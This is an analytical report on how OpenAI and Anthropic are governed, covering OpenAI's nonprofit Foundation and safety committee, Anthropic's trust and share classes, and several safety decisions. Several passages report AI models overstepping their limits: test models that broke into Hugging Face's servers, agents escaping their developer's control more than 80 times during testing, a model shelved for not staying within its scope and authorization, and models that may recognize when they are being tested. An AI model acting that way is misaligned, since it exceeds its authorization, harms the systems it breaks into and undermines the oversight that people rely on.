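| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The caps would have been better for the nonprofit only if OpenAI's value passed about $1.35 trillion. But they were meant for a future in which one AI company earns a huge share of the world's income, and Not For Private Gain objects that investors' influence would then have no limit. The effect on safety is less clear, because Weiss's example of a capped owner who opposes a safety feature no longer applies, but investors now keep their full share of any profit from moving fast.

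Ordinary shares are also easier to sell to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

The law professor Maroussia Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that leading AI companies, despite their different structures, all settle conflicts in favor of financial interest. OpenAI's history partly supports her, since the changes of 2019 and 2025 each gave investors more. But the original plan for the 2025 change would have given them even more, and two officials with no stake in the company got it changed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

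### What the states required

The conditions are in a memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Department of Justice (2025), dated October 27, 2025, and in a similar statement from Delaware. These matter most for safety:

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | The Foundation may give up the shares that carry this power |
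| Safety decisions | Directors must consider only the mission | OpenAI has not publicly defined which decisions count |
| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds | The contract that puts this into practice is not public |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair and, within a year, one more person serve only on the Foundation's board | Everyone else may serve on both boards |
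| Large changes | The company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself, change its mission or create most kinds of new voting stock | Largely the same people sit on both sides |
| Notice | The Foundation tells California 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or of mission | The state gets time to respond but no veto |

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than a requirement to give outsiders' losses full weight (w = 1). In the invented company from earlier, releasing a model a month early earned an extra $2 billion. If the expected harm was $1 billion, a board with w = 1 would still release the model early, because the profit was larger than the harm. A board that may consider only the mission has to ignore the $2 billion. It would wait unless the delay cost the public more than $1 billion, for instance because hospitals had to do without a useful tool.

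Directors who want to release a model can still find arguments that fit the rule. They could argue that profit pays for safety research, or that OpenAI must stay in the lead to influence its rivals. Both arguments might be true, which would make it hard for a court to find that the directors had broken the rule.

Another weakness in the Foundation's control is that its own board can give it up. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares, Class N, and lasts only as long as it holds them. There is little public sign that the nonprofit's directors resisted the 2024 plan to end their control, so the states can't assume a future board would refuse a similar one. California's 21 days would give Bonta time to negotiate or go to court.

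The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. This wording does not rule out removal by other stockholders, though the Foundation would still choose any replacement.

### One release, from test to veto

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the test results cross one of the framework's danger thresholds and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It makes a recommendation, and Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether to release the model. If the decision is no, the safety committee has nothing to veto.

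If he says yes, the committee can ask for more data, request a delay, require extra safeguards or halt the release. It can do this even when the model is within the thresholds, which is useful if the thresholds are out of date. Not For Private Gain found that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, although it had promised a review at least once a year. OpenAI announced in August that it would update the framework.

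The company would then have to comply, because the memorandum calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If managers ignored a veto, the Foundation could try to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. California could take a dispute under the memorandum to the San Francisco Superior Court. A user or researcher who thought the committee had overlooked a danger probably could not bring such a dispute, since the memorandum applies only to the state and OpenAI.

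OpenAI has more freedom to change the earlier steps. In May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. California can penalize the company for breaking it. According to Not For Private Gain, that document omits the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. The group's role therefore depends on the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote and can change.

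### Has the committee used its power?

In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no sign that it had ever made the company follow its values (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The dismissal of Altman in 2023 was arguably such a sign, though it was reversed. In May 2026, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, gave some more evidence when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

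In their courtroom report for The Verge, Lopatto and Field (2026) also covered the two formal requests for a delay. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had less formally asked for information or data before its final review, and that this "wound up actually causing a delay". He said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

Kolter was under oath, but he was testifying in a case about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, and an active committee helped the company's defense. The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for minor delays. Formal requests could include both a two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait that let a rival release first, but only the longer wait would show that the committee can make the company give up something valuable.

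The committee might also affect decisions without making any request. If managers expect it to object to a poorly tested model, they may run the tests before asking to release it. In that case, both a strong committee and a weak one would issue few vetoes.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to an explanation quoted in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). It is unclear from that explanation whether the safety committee had any part in the decision.

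### Can it stop a dangerous test?

The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers were still in testing, so a power to halt releases would not have stopped them. The committee's authority may extend beyond releases, because the memorandum covers safety practices in "model development and deployment" and the approval right applies to the company's safety and security actions in general. If these terms are read broadly, the committee could insist on approving any test that gives a model hacking tools and removes its usual safeguards. A narrower reading would let it review how the company runs such tests but block only the release. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the contract.

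Outsiders also do not know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June 2026. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has since given the committee oversight of the investigation into the break-in.

The committee would need enough people to use a broad power well. Fortune (2025) reported that it had four members, and Kolter said at the time that it dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. Its members are all part-time directors. Kolter testified that about 200 people at the company work on safety, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee them.

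The Foundation may be able to fix this itself. Under the memorandum, the company must supply, free of charge, the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee has no staff, it could therefore be because the Foundation has not asked for any, rather than because the company has refused.

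The committee also depends on what the company's safety teams find, and those teams keep changing. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts the preparedness team as the third safety group OpenAI has broken up, after superalignment and AGI readiness. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the work of the first two. But each reorganization can leave a part-time director unsure whom to ask about a particular danger.

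### Two directors out of eleven

Kolter and Paul Christiano are the only ones of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's board decides by simple majority and everyone votes, replacing the company's directors takes six votes. Kolter and Christiano would need to persuade four of the other nine, who would be voting on their colleagues and perhaps on themselves.

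The safety committee has had a similar problem. In November 2025 it had four members, and Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't on the company's board, so the other three must have served on both boards. They had a duty to consider only the mission when deciding safety matters, but had to balance the mission against stockholders' returns in the company's other business.

Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. California's memorandum refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean that someone already on the board in October 2025 had to leave the company's board. OpenAI instead added a new person, which satisfies Delaware's version. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, also accepts this as meeting the requirement. The difference matters a little, because having an existing director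 leave the company's board would have reduced the number of people serving on both boards by one.

Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers, according to Not For Private Gain. The report card's critics point to a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and say that Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold Cerebras shares. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies.

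None of this proves that a director has put money ahead of safety. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law expert, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because the law requires so little disclosure. She thinks the deal protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but said of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

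One advantage of overlap is that directors know more about the company. The independent directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they could not find out what was happening inside OpenAI, and directors who also sit on the company's board have less of this problem. Kolter's position may be the best compromise. He can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors receive, but he owes no duty to its stockholders. Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Two more directors on the same terms would bring the Foundation closer to a majority that is both independent and informed.

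### The Foundation's money

The OpenAI Foundation held $167 billion in equity and share rights at the end of 2025, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. It gives grants through three programs: life sciences and curing diseases, AI resilience, and civil society and philanthropy. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

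That is about 0.6% of its holdings. The OpenAI Foundation is not subject to the American law requiring private foundations to pay out roughly 5% a year, which in its case would be more than $8 billion. Not For Private Gain finds the pace odd, given that Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026. Possible innocent explanations are that the Foundation is new and that most of its wealth is in shares that are hard to sell before an IPO.

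For safety, it matters more whether this wealth makes the Foundation reluctant to slow the company down. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.7 billion on paper, more than the minimum it planned to give away in a year. Read literally, the mission-only rule requires directors to ignore that loss in safety decisions, because the Foundation is itself a stockholder. They might still be tempted to think a richer Foundation could do more good.

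Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, seems to see the Foundation mainly as a donor. When lawyers at the Musk trial asked him whether it had staff for AI safety research, he said it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was right that the Foundation does not do safety research, but the states left it in control so that somebody outside the company's management could overrule the company on safety.

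### What the Musk verdict decided

Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, claimed that it had deceived him by accepting his donations and then abandoning its nonprofit mission. He testified that he had supported having a for-profit arm but objected to Altman and Brockman "stealing the charity", according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Bloomberg Government reports that he wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages, the removal of both men and the reversal of the restructuring.

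The Sacramento Bee (2026) reports that the jury rejected Musk's case on May 18, 2026, because he had waited too long to sue. Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI betrayed its mission, because a claim that comes too late fails whether or not it is true. It is even weaker evidence about safety. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's own company, xAI, also competes directly with OpenAI, and a victory would have hurt OpenAI badly whatever its effect on the mission.

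The attorneys general were not parties to the case, and Musk's delay does not prevent them from acting. California agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI had left out no important facts. After the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics, asked Bonta to investigate the Cerebras contract, which OpenAI signed about two months after the memorandum, and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. If OpenAI hid a material plan during the review, the state could argue that the company had not met the condition.

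### The critics' report card and OpenAI's answer

EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote the *OpenAI Report Card*, which came out about a year after the deal. The *Report Card* cites a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own, and EyesOnOpenAI sent him a letter that month. The coalition has more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

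The critics concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" for nonprofit control, but not the intent. That seems fair, given how few directors are separate. They also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and dismantling its safety teams. Fortune (2026) found that the mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 no longer included the word "safely", which had been in every earlier filing. But the first accusation is weaker than it sounds, because the memorandum ties directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and different wording on a tax form does not change that legal duty. The new wording may still reflect the company's priorities.

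Not For Private Gain had made a more detailed assessment of 20 commitments in September 2026. It judged that OpenAI had met five. It presumed that OpenAI had met eight more, mostly because it knew of nothing to the contrary. It called three "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. Outsiders could confirm only a quarter of the commitments, so the public record is a poor basis for judging OpenAI's compliance.

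OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked in October 2025 how it would keep the Foundation independent, Route Fifty reports. It did defend its safety practices in November 2026, after Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company over the Hugging Face break-in. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and he pointed to the detailed reports the company had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

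Other companies' models have also broken into real systems during testing, but that doesn't answer Bonta's charge that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed 27 of those incidents. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. Under the memorandum, senior people from OpenAI are supposed to be available to meet his office every quarter, but those meetings evidently did not give him what he wanted.

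Bonta brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The fines could be trivial. At $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, they would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, though it might count differently. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. Such an order could set rules for how OpenAI tests its models before release, which is where the safety committee's power is least clear.

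## Can Anthropic's trust overrule its founders and investors?

OpenAI's safety committee can halt the release of a model, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can do so directly in only one kind of case. The Trust's main power is to choose four of the company's seven directors, so trustees who object to a decision usually have to persuade directors to act. The trustees also face a stronger group of founders than OpenAI's board did in 2023, because Anthropic's seven founders have held a majority of general shareholder votes since the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

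### What the trust was built to do

Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, according to a 2023 article by the lawyers who helped design it, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Most trusts exist for particular people, such as somebody's grandchildren, but the trustees of a purpose trust must use their powers to achieve a stated aim. Anthropic's trustees must make sure that the company combines its pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

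The trustees are therefore supposed to weigh profit against safety, much as the directors do. An Anthropic trustee who accepted some extra risk for a large commercial gain would not necessarily be breaching any duty. OpenAI's rule is stricter, since it requires safety decisions to be based only on the mission.

The trust's power grew in stages. At first it could elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees now choose their own successors for one-year terms, but must first consult the directors and the chief executive.

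The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources they reasonably need, though it may withhold confidential customer information or refuse a clearly unreasonable expense. They also get advance notice of certain major steps. These include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. The OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman had no comparable arrangement when they stopped trusting what he told them.

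The lawyers also said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, as a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their power. The required supermajority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected to this provision, saying that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, and had not published the terms that would settle whether it could.

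The trust's terms were still secret on October 22, 2026, when *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) called the trust opaque. Four days later, Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the agreement as one of 33 exhibits.

### Five classes of stock

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes, and only Class A was for sale in the IPO.

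| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Right to profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust, which has a single share | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has a single share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
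| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One vote per share, up to 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Lichtenberg explains that issuing more stock cannot dilute the founders' 50.1%, and that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the Class F share votes. But no founder has the personal control that Zuckerberg has at Meta. If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the public's Class A votes. For example, if six founders remain and split evenly on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes support, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40 and the proposal passes.

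The founders' ordinary shares give them more votes. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, for a total of roughly 1.7 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million nonvoting shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies that the company has around 17 billion shares. Subtracting the nonvoting stock held by Amazon, Google and the fund leaves about 11 billion Class A shares. The founders own some 15% of those, which would bring their total to about 58% of the general vote. That percentage will fall as they sell shares or honor their pledges to give away 80% of their equity, though perhaps more slowly than one would expect, because Rijo found two agreements that irrevocably let Dario Amodei vote charities' shares.

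With the IPO, investors lost the right to elect their own director. Loops reports that common shareholders previously elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors with preferred shares elected a third, Yasmin Razavi. The founders control the general vote that now fills all three seats, and the trust kept its four seats.

Anthropic had asked its shareholders to approve the new structure in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. That is evidence against the theory that AI companies always settle conflicts in favor of investors. But investors gave up control without giving up profit, and they had reason to expect a good return. Technology companies that went public with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, according to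 figures Lichtenberg cites.

New investors did not seem to mind either. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reports that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares opened 34% above their $83 offer price and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

### If the trust wants to replace a director

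The trustees have the most power in a dispute over a director they elected. For example, they could remove Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder, even if every Anthropic founder and investor objected. They have no power over the seats held by Dario and Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic's charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's four seats (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). The board's nominating committee can put the trustees' choice for that seat to an employee vote.

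Daniela Amodei, the company's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that listed companies normally need independent directors there, but Nasdaq exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board. She can therefore help decide whether her staff can vote on someone the trustees chose to oversee her.

The trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors, so it needs the fourth seat for a majority. If its three directors disagreed with the three elected by the general vote, the director in the fourth seat would decide. Employees who rejected the trustees' candidate for that seat could leave the trust without a majority until it found someone they would accept.

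An empty seat has the same effect. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by October 7, when loops wrote. That left three directors on each side, so the trust no longer had a majority. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so for at least four months Dario Amodei could have won any evenly divided vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

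### If the founders want to release a model and the trust objects

If the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is inadequately tested, the trustees may be unable to stop them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz reported that the trust could block important decisions, but it could block most releases only if its directors cooperated.

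According to Sharma, a group of staff called the Frontier Red Team first studies whether the model could help cyberattackers. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, also requires Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee, decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and whether the resulting plan to develop or release a model can go ahead. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

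The policy makes one exception, which applies when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risks that other companies pose anyway. The board and the trust must then both explicitly approve the Risk Report, so the trustees can block the founders by refusing.

A veto makes sense here because the claim is a version of the replacement argument, which is convenient for any company that wants to go ahead.

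The difficulty is deciding when a case relies "heavily" on rivals. A report might put the chance of a serious accident at 2%, call this acceptable because of the model's benefits, and add that competitors are no safer. Management could then say that the benefits alone justify the release, so it doesn't need the trust's approval. Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the required approvals before it proceeds.

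The veto is also less secure than the trust's power to elect directors, because it comes from a company policy and not from the charter. Anthropic has rewritten that policy before, including in February 2026, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Kevin Frazier observes that the IPO documents contain no explicit rule sending a dangerous model to the board. This is compatible with Sharma's account, because the rule that does exist is in a separate policy and covers only one kind of argument.

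In every other case, the trustees would have to work through the board. If the three directors elected by the general vote favored the release, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against it to block it. If one of them voted for it, the founders would win 4–3. The trust's directors do not have to take its instructions, and one of them might think the tests were good enough. The trustees could replace that director, but probably not within a week. They would have a better chance in a slower dispute, such as one over whether to start a training run planned for the following year.

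The board could also dismiss Dario Amodei, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Unlike Altman, who had no special votes, Amodei and the other founders would still hold 50.1% of the general vote. They might also be able to use the staff's votes against the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

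At OpenAI the employees had no formal vote and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff can make the same threat, and they also have Class E shares. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these shares as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Staff lose them if they join a competitor, according to Rijo. The staff would not necessarily side with the founders. Many joined because they worry about AI, and they might back trustees who could point to a specific danger. But they also own shares whose price might fall if a release were late.

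Lack of money should not force the trustees to give in. Sharma suggests that before any launch, a company's finance chief should work out what a 90-day delay would cost, so that the board knows whether the company can afford one. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the IPO. The $70.7 billion that it must pay in the year after September 2026 averages about $17 billion per 90 days, which it could pay even if it took in no new revenue during the delay. Founders could not plausibly say that a three-month delay would bankrupt Anthropic, though they could still argue that the company would lose customers or fall behind its competitors.

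### If investors want the trust gone

Suppose the trustees force a long delay, the share price falls by a third, and the largest investors decide to get rid of the trust. In an ordinary vote, they would lose to the founders even if every other holder of Class A stock joined them. Amazon and Google could not vote. Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as warning buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

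A takeover would not help them much more, because the directors of a public benefit corporation need not accept the highest bid. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors did not have that freedom when Elon Musk made his offer. A bidder for Anthropic would also have to win over the founders, who control the general vote, and would still face a board with a majority chosen by the trust.

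That leaves the override that the lawyers described in 2023, which Fried and Reiter were still calling a "kill switch" in May 2026. Loops did not find it in the charter that Anthropic adopted in September. That charter let the trust's stock turn into ordinary shares only if the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. Loops inferred that any way to dismantle the trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was not yet public.

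If Mowshowitz has read the later filing correctly, a power to overrule the trust survived the IPO, but the founders and employees now hold it. It is less clear whether outside investors can also overrule the trust on their own. If the founders' Class F share counts in the vote, they cannot, because the remaining 49.9% can never be a supermajority. If that share is excluded, a coalition of large funds might succeed without the founders. This is possible, since the trust agreement excludes the share when calculating which shareholders may sue, but Mowshowitz's reading suggests that it counts in this vote. Either way, the kill switch that Fried and Reiter said protected investors now looks more like a protection for the founders.

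The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders would then control the general vote, which fills three of the seven board seats. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups with three-year terms, an arrangement that companies once used to discourage hostile takeovers. If one of the three seats came up each year, investors would need three annual elections to fill them all, and would still hold only a minority of the board. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, but thinks the founders will largely run it until then.

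### Who can take the trust to court?

Investors who cannot abolish the trust might sue to make it follow its own rules. Sharma found that the trust agreement makes this difficult, because an outside shareholder or group must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a full year before suing and keep that much until the case ends. The calculation excludes the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own.

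There are about 11 billion Class A shares, so 10% would be 1.1 billion shares, worth about $91 billion at the offer price, which is more than Anthropic raised in the IPO. By comparison, $2 million of stock is enough to sue the directors over their balancing duty. Someone who first bought shares in the IPO could not sue over the trust before November 2027, however many they bought.

The high threshold protects trustees from investors who are angry about a delay or who think the trustees are too timid. Large shareholders, the trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can enforce the agreement, but members of the public cannot. If the trustees gave in to the founders too easily, neither Anthropic nor the founders would have much reason to complain, though a dissenting trustee might.

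### Are the founders the right people to protect the mission from?

Anthropic's case for its structure rests on its founders' character. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. They set up the trust voluntarily, and the share that gives them control pays them nothing. Public investors may own the stock for a week and never think about AI safety. If investors are the main danger to the mission, it makes sense to give the votes to people who have cared about the mission from the start.

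The founders still have a lot of money at stake. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares were worth about $20 billion. A founder who gave away 80% would keep about $4 billion, and would lose $400 million of that if the share price fell 10%. The founders might also want Anthropic to grow for unselfish reasons, because a more valuable company means more money for charity and, in their view, more influence over the industry. Those motives could make them too quick to accept a risky release even if they didn't care about personal wealth.

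Anthropic said it created the trust because directors answered only to stockholders. Since the IPO, the founders have been the most powerful stockholders, so the Class F share already does much of the trust's intended job of shielding the company from investors. The trust could also protect against the founders' mistakes, but it is weaker at this because they may be able to overrule it with the staff's help. They would still have to do so openly and persuade their employees, whereas Meta's directors have no comparable way to make Zuckerberg explain himself.

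Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges" when the public benefit becomes costly. Other experts in the same report, carried by ABC News, said that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure that benefit. In *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, who studies unequal voting rights at Harvard Law School, discussed what would make a commitment to safety last even in "stark tension with profit". Judging by the filings, Anthropic's commitment is well protected against outside shareholders. If the founders' judgment changed, that commitment would depend on four directors staying united and on which side the employees took.

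### Who the trustees are

The prospectus describes the trust as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg lists the four people who held its five seats in October 2026:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
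- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a "good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems right. Governance experience may be enough for choosing directors. Bernanke knows how an institution resists pressure from people who want quick results, and Stubbs is used to judging technical claims outside his own field. But the trustees also have to approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on what rivals are doing, which requires knowing whether a test result is reassuring or the model merely recognized the test. They can ask Anthropic for resources, which could include independent experts.

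Turnover among the trustees makes this harder. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, left the trust in January 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was joining. Cuéllar was not among the four trustees in October. Two of those four had served for less than five months when *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the IPO would put more pressure on the company's governance.

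When Anthropic filed its prospectus, the board's safety and risk committee had no AI researchers. Its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. Narasimhan does know a great deal about testing dangerous products before selling them. OpenAI's Foundation has two AI researchers among its directors, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, and Christiano was one of the Anthropic trust's original five trustees.

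## When safety cost money or time, who decided?

The powers of OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust matter most when caution means losing money or time. Five decisions between May 2024 and November 2026 give some idea of who decides in those cases. In two, the company chose speed or kept the option to move fast, and in the other three, the company gave up money or time.

The five cases are not a fair sample. Companies like to announce their careful decisions, while news of rushed ones tends to come from unhappy staff. Many decisions of both kinds never become public.

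### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams.

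Waiting would have lost OpenAI some publicity and perhaps a few weeks of sales. Under the version of the Preparedness Framework then in force, OpenAI's leaders made release decisions and the board could reverse them. There is no public sign that the board considered reversing this one. The board did not create its Safety and Security Committee until two weeks after the launch, and Altman was one of the committee's first members. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI disputes the lawsuit.

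In August 2024 OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-4o and rated the model a medium risk. The framework allowed models with that rating to be released, so a longer test would probably not have stopped the launch, at least not over the dangers OpenAI was measuring. But its leaders had chosen the launch date before they knew the results, so a bad result would have been very awkward to act on.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, February 2026

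Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each higher level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, says the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its safety procedures.

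Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this promise with two lists. One contains the precautions Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do. The other contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks low. Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and it promises to follow them only when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

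The lists differ most for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong case that even a leading government's hackers could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. In its own list, Anthropic commits to ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development, and regular checks of how its models behave. It could do all of this and still have a model that such hackers could steal.

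Anthropic's main reason was the replacement argument. It wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

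Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Anthropic had anticipated this criticism in the policy, writing that it had always intended the document to change. By July 8 the policy had reached version 3.4.

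Under the previous version of the policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed that rule, its directors voted for the change. The trustees could advise on the change but not block it, and their advice does not appear to be public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust, which the trustees could use to tell the public each year what they advised.

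The change made it more important who controls Anthropic, because its leaders now weigh a model's risks against its benefits case by case. The old policy was supposed to lead to a pause if safeguards were inadequate, whoever was in charge, unless someone rewrote it first.

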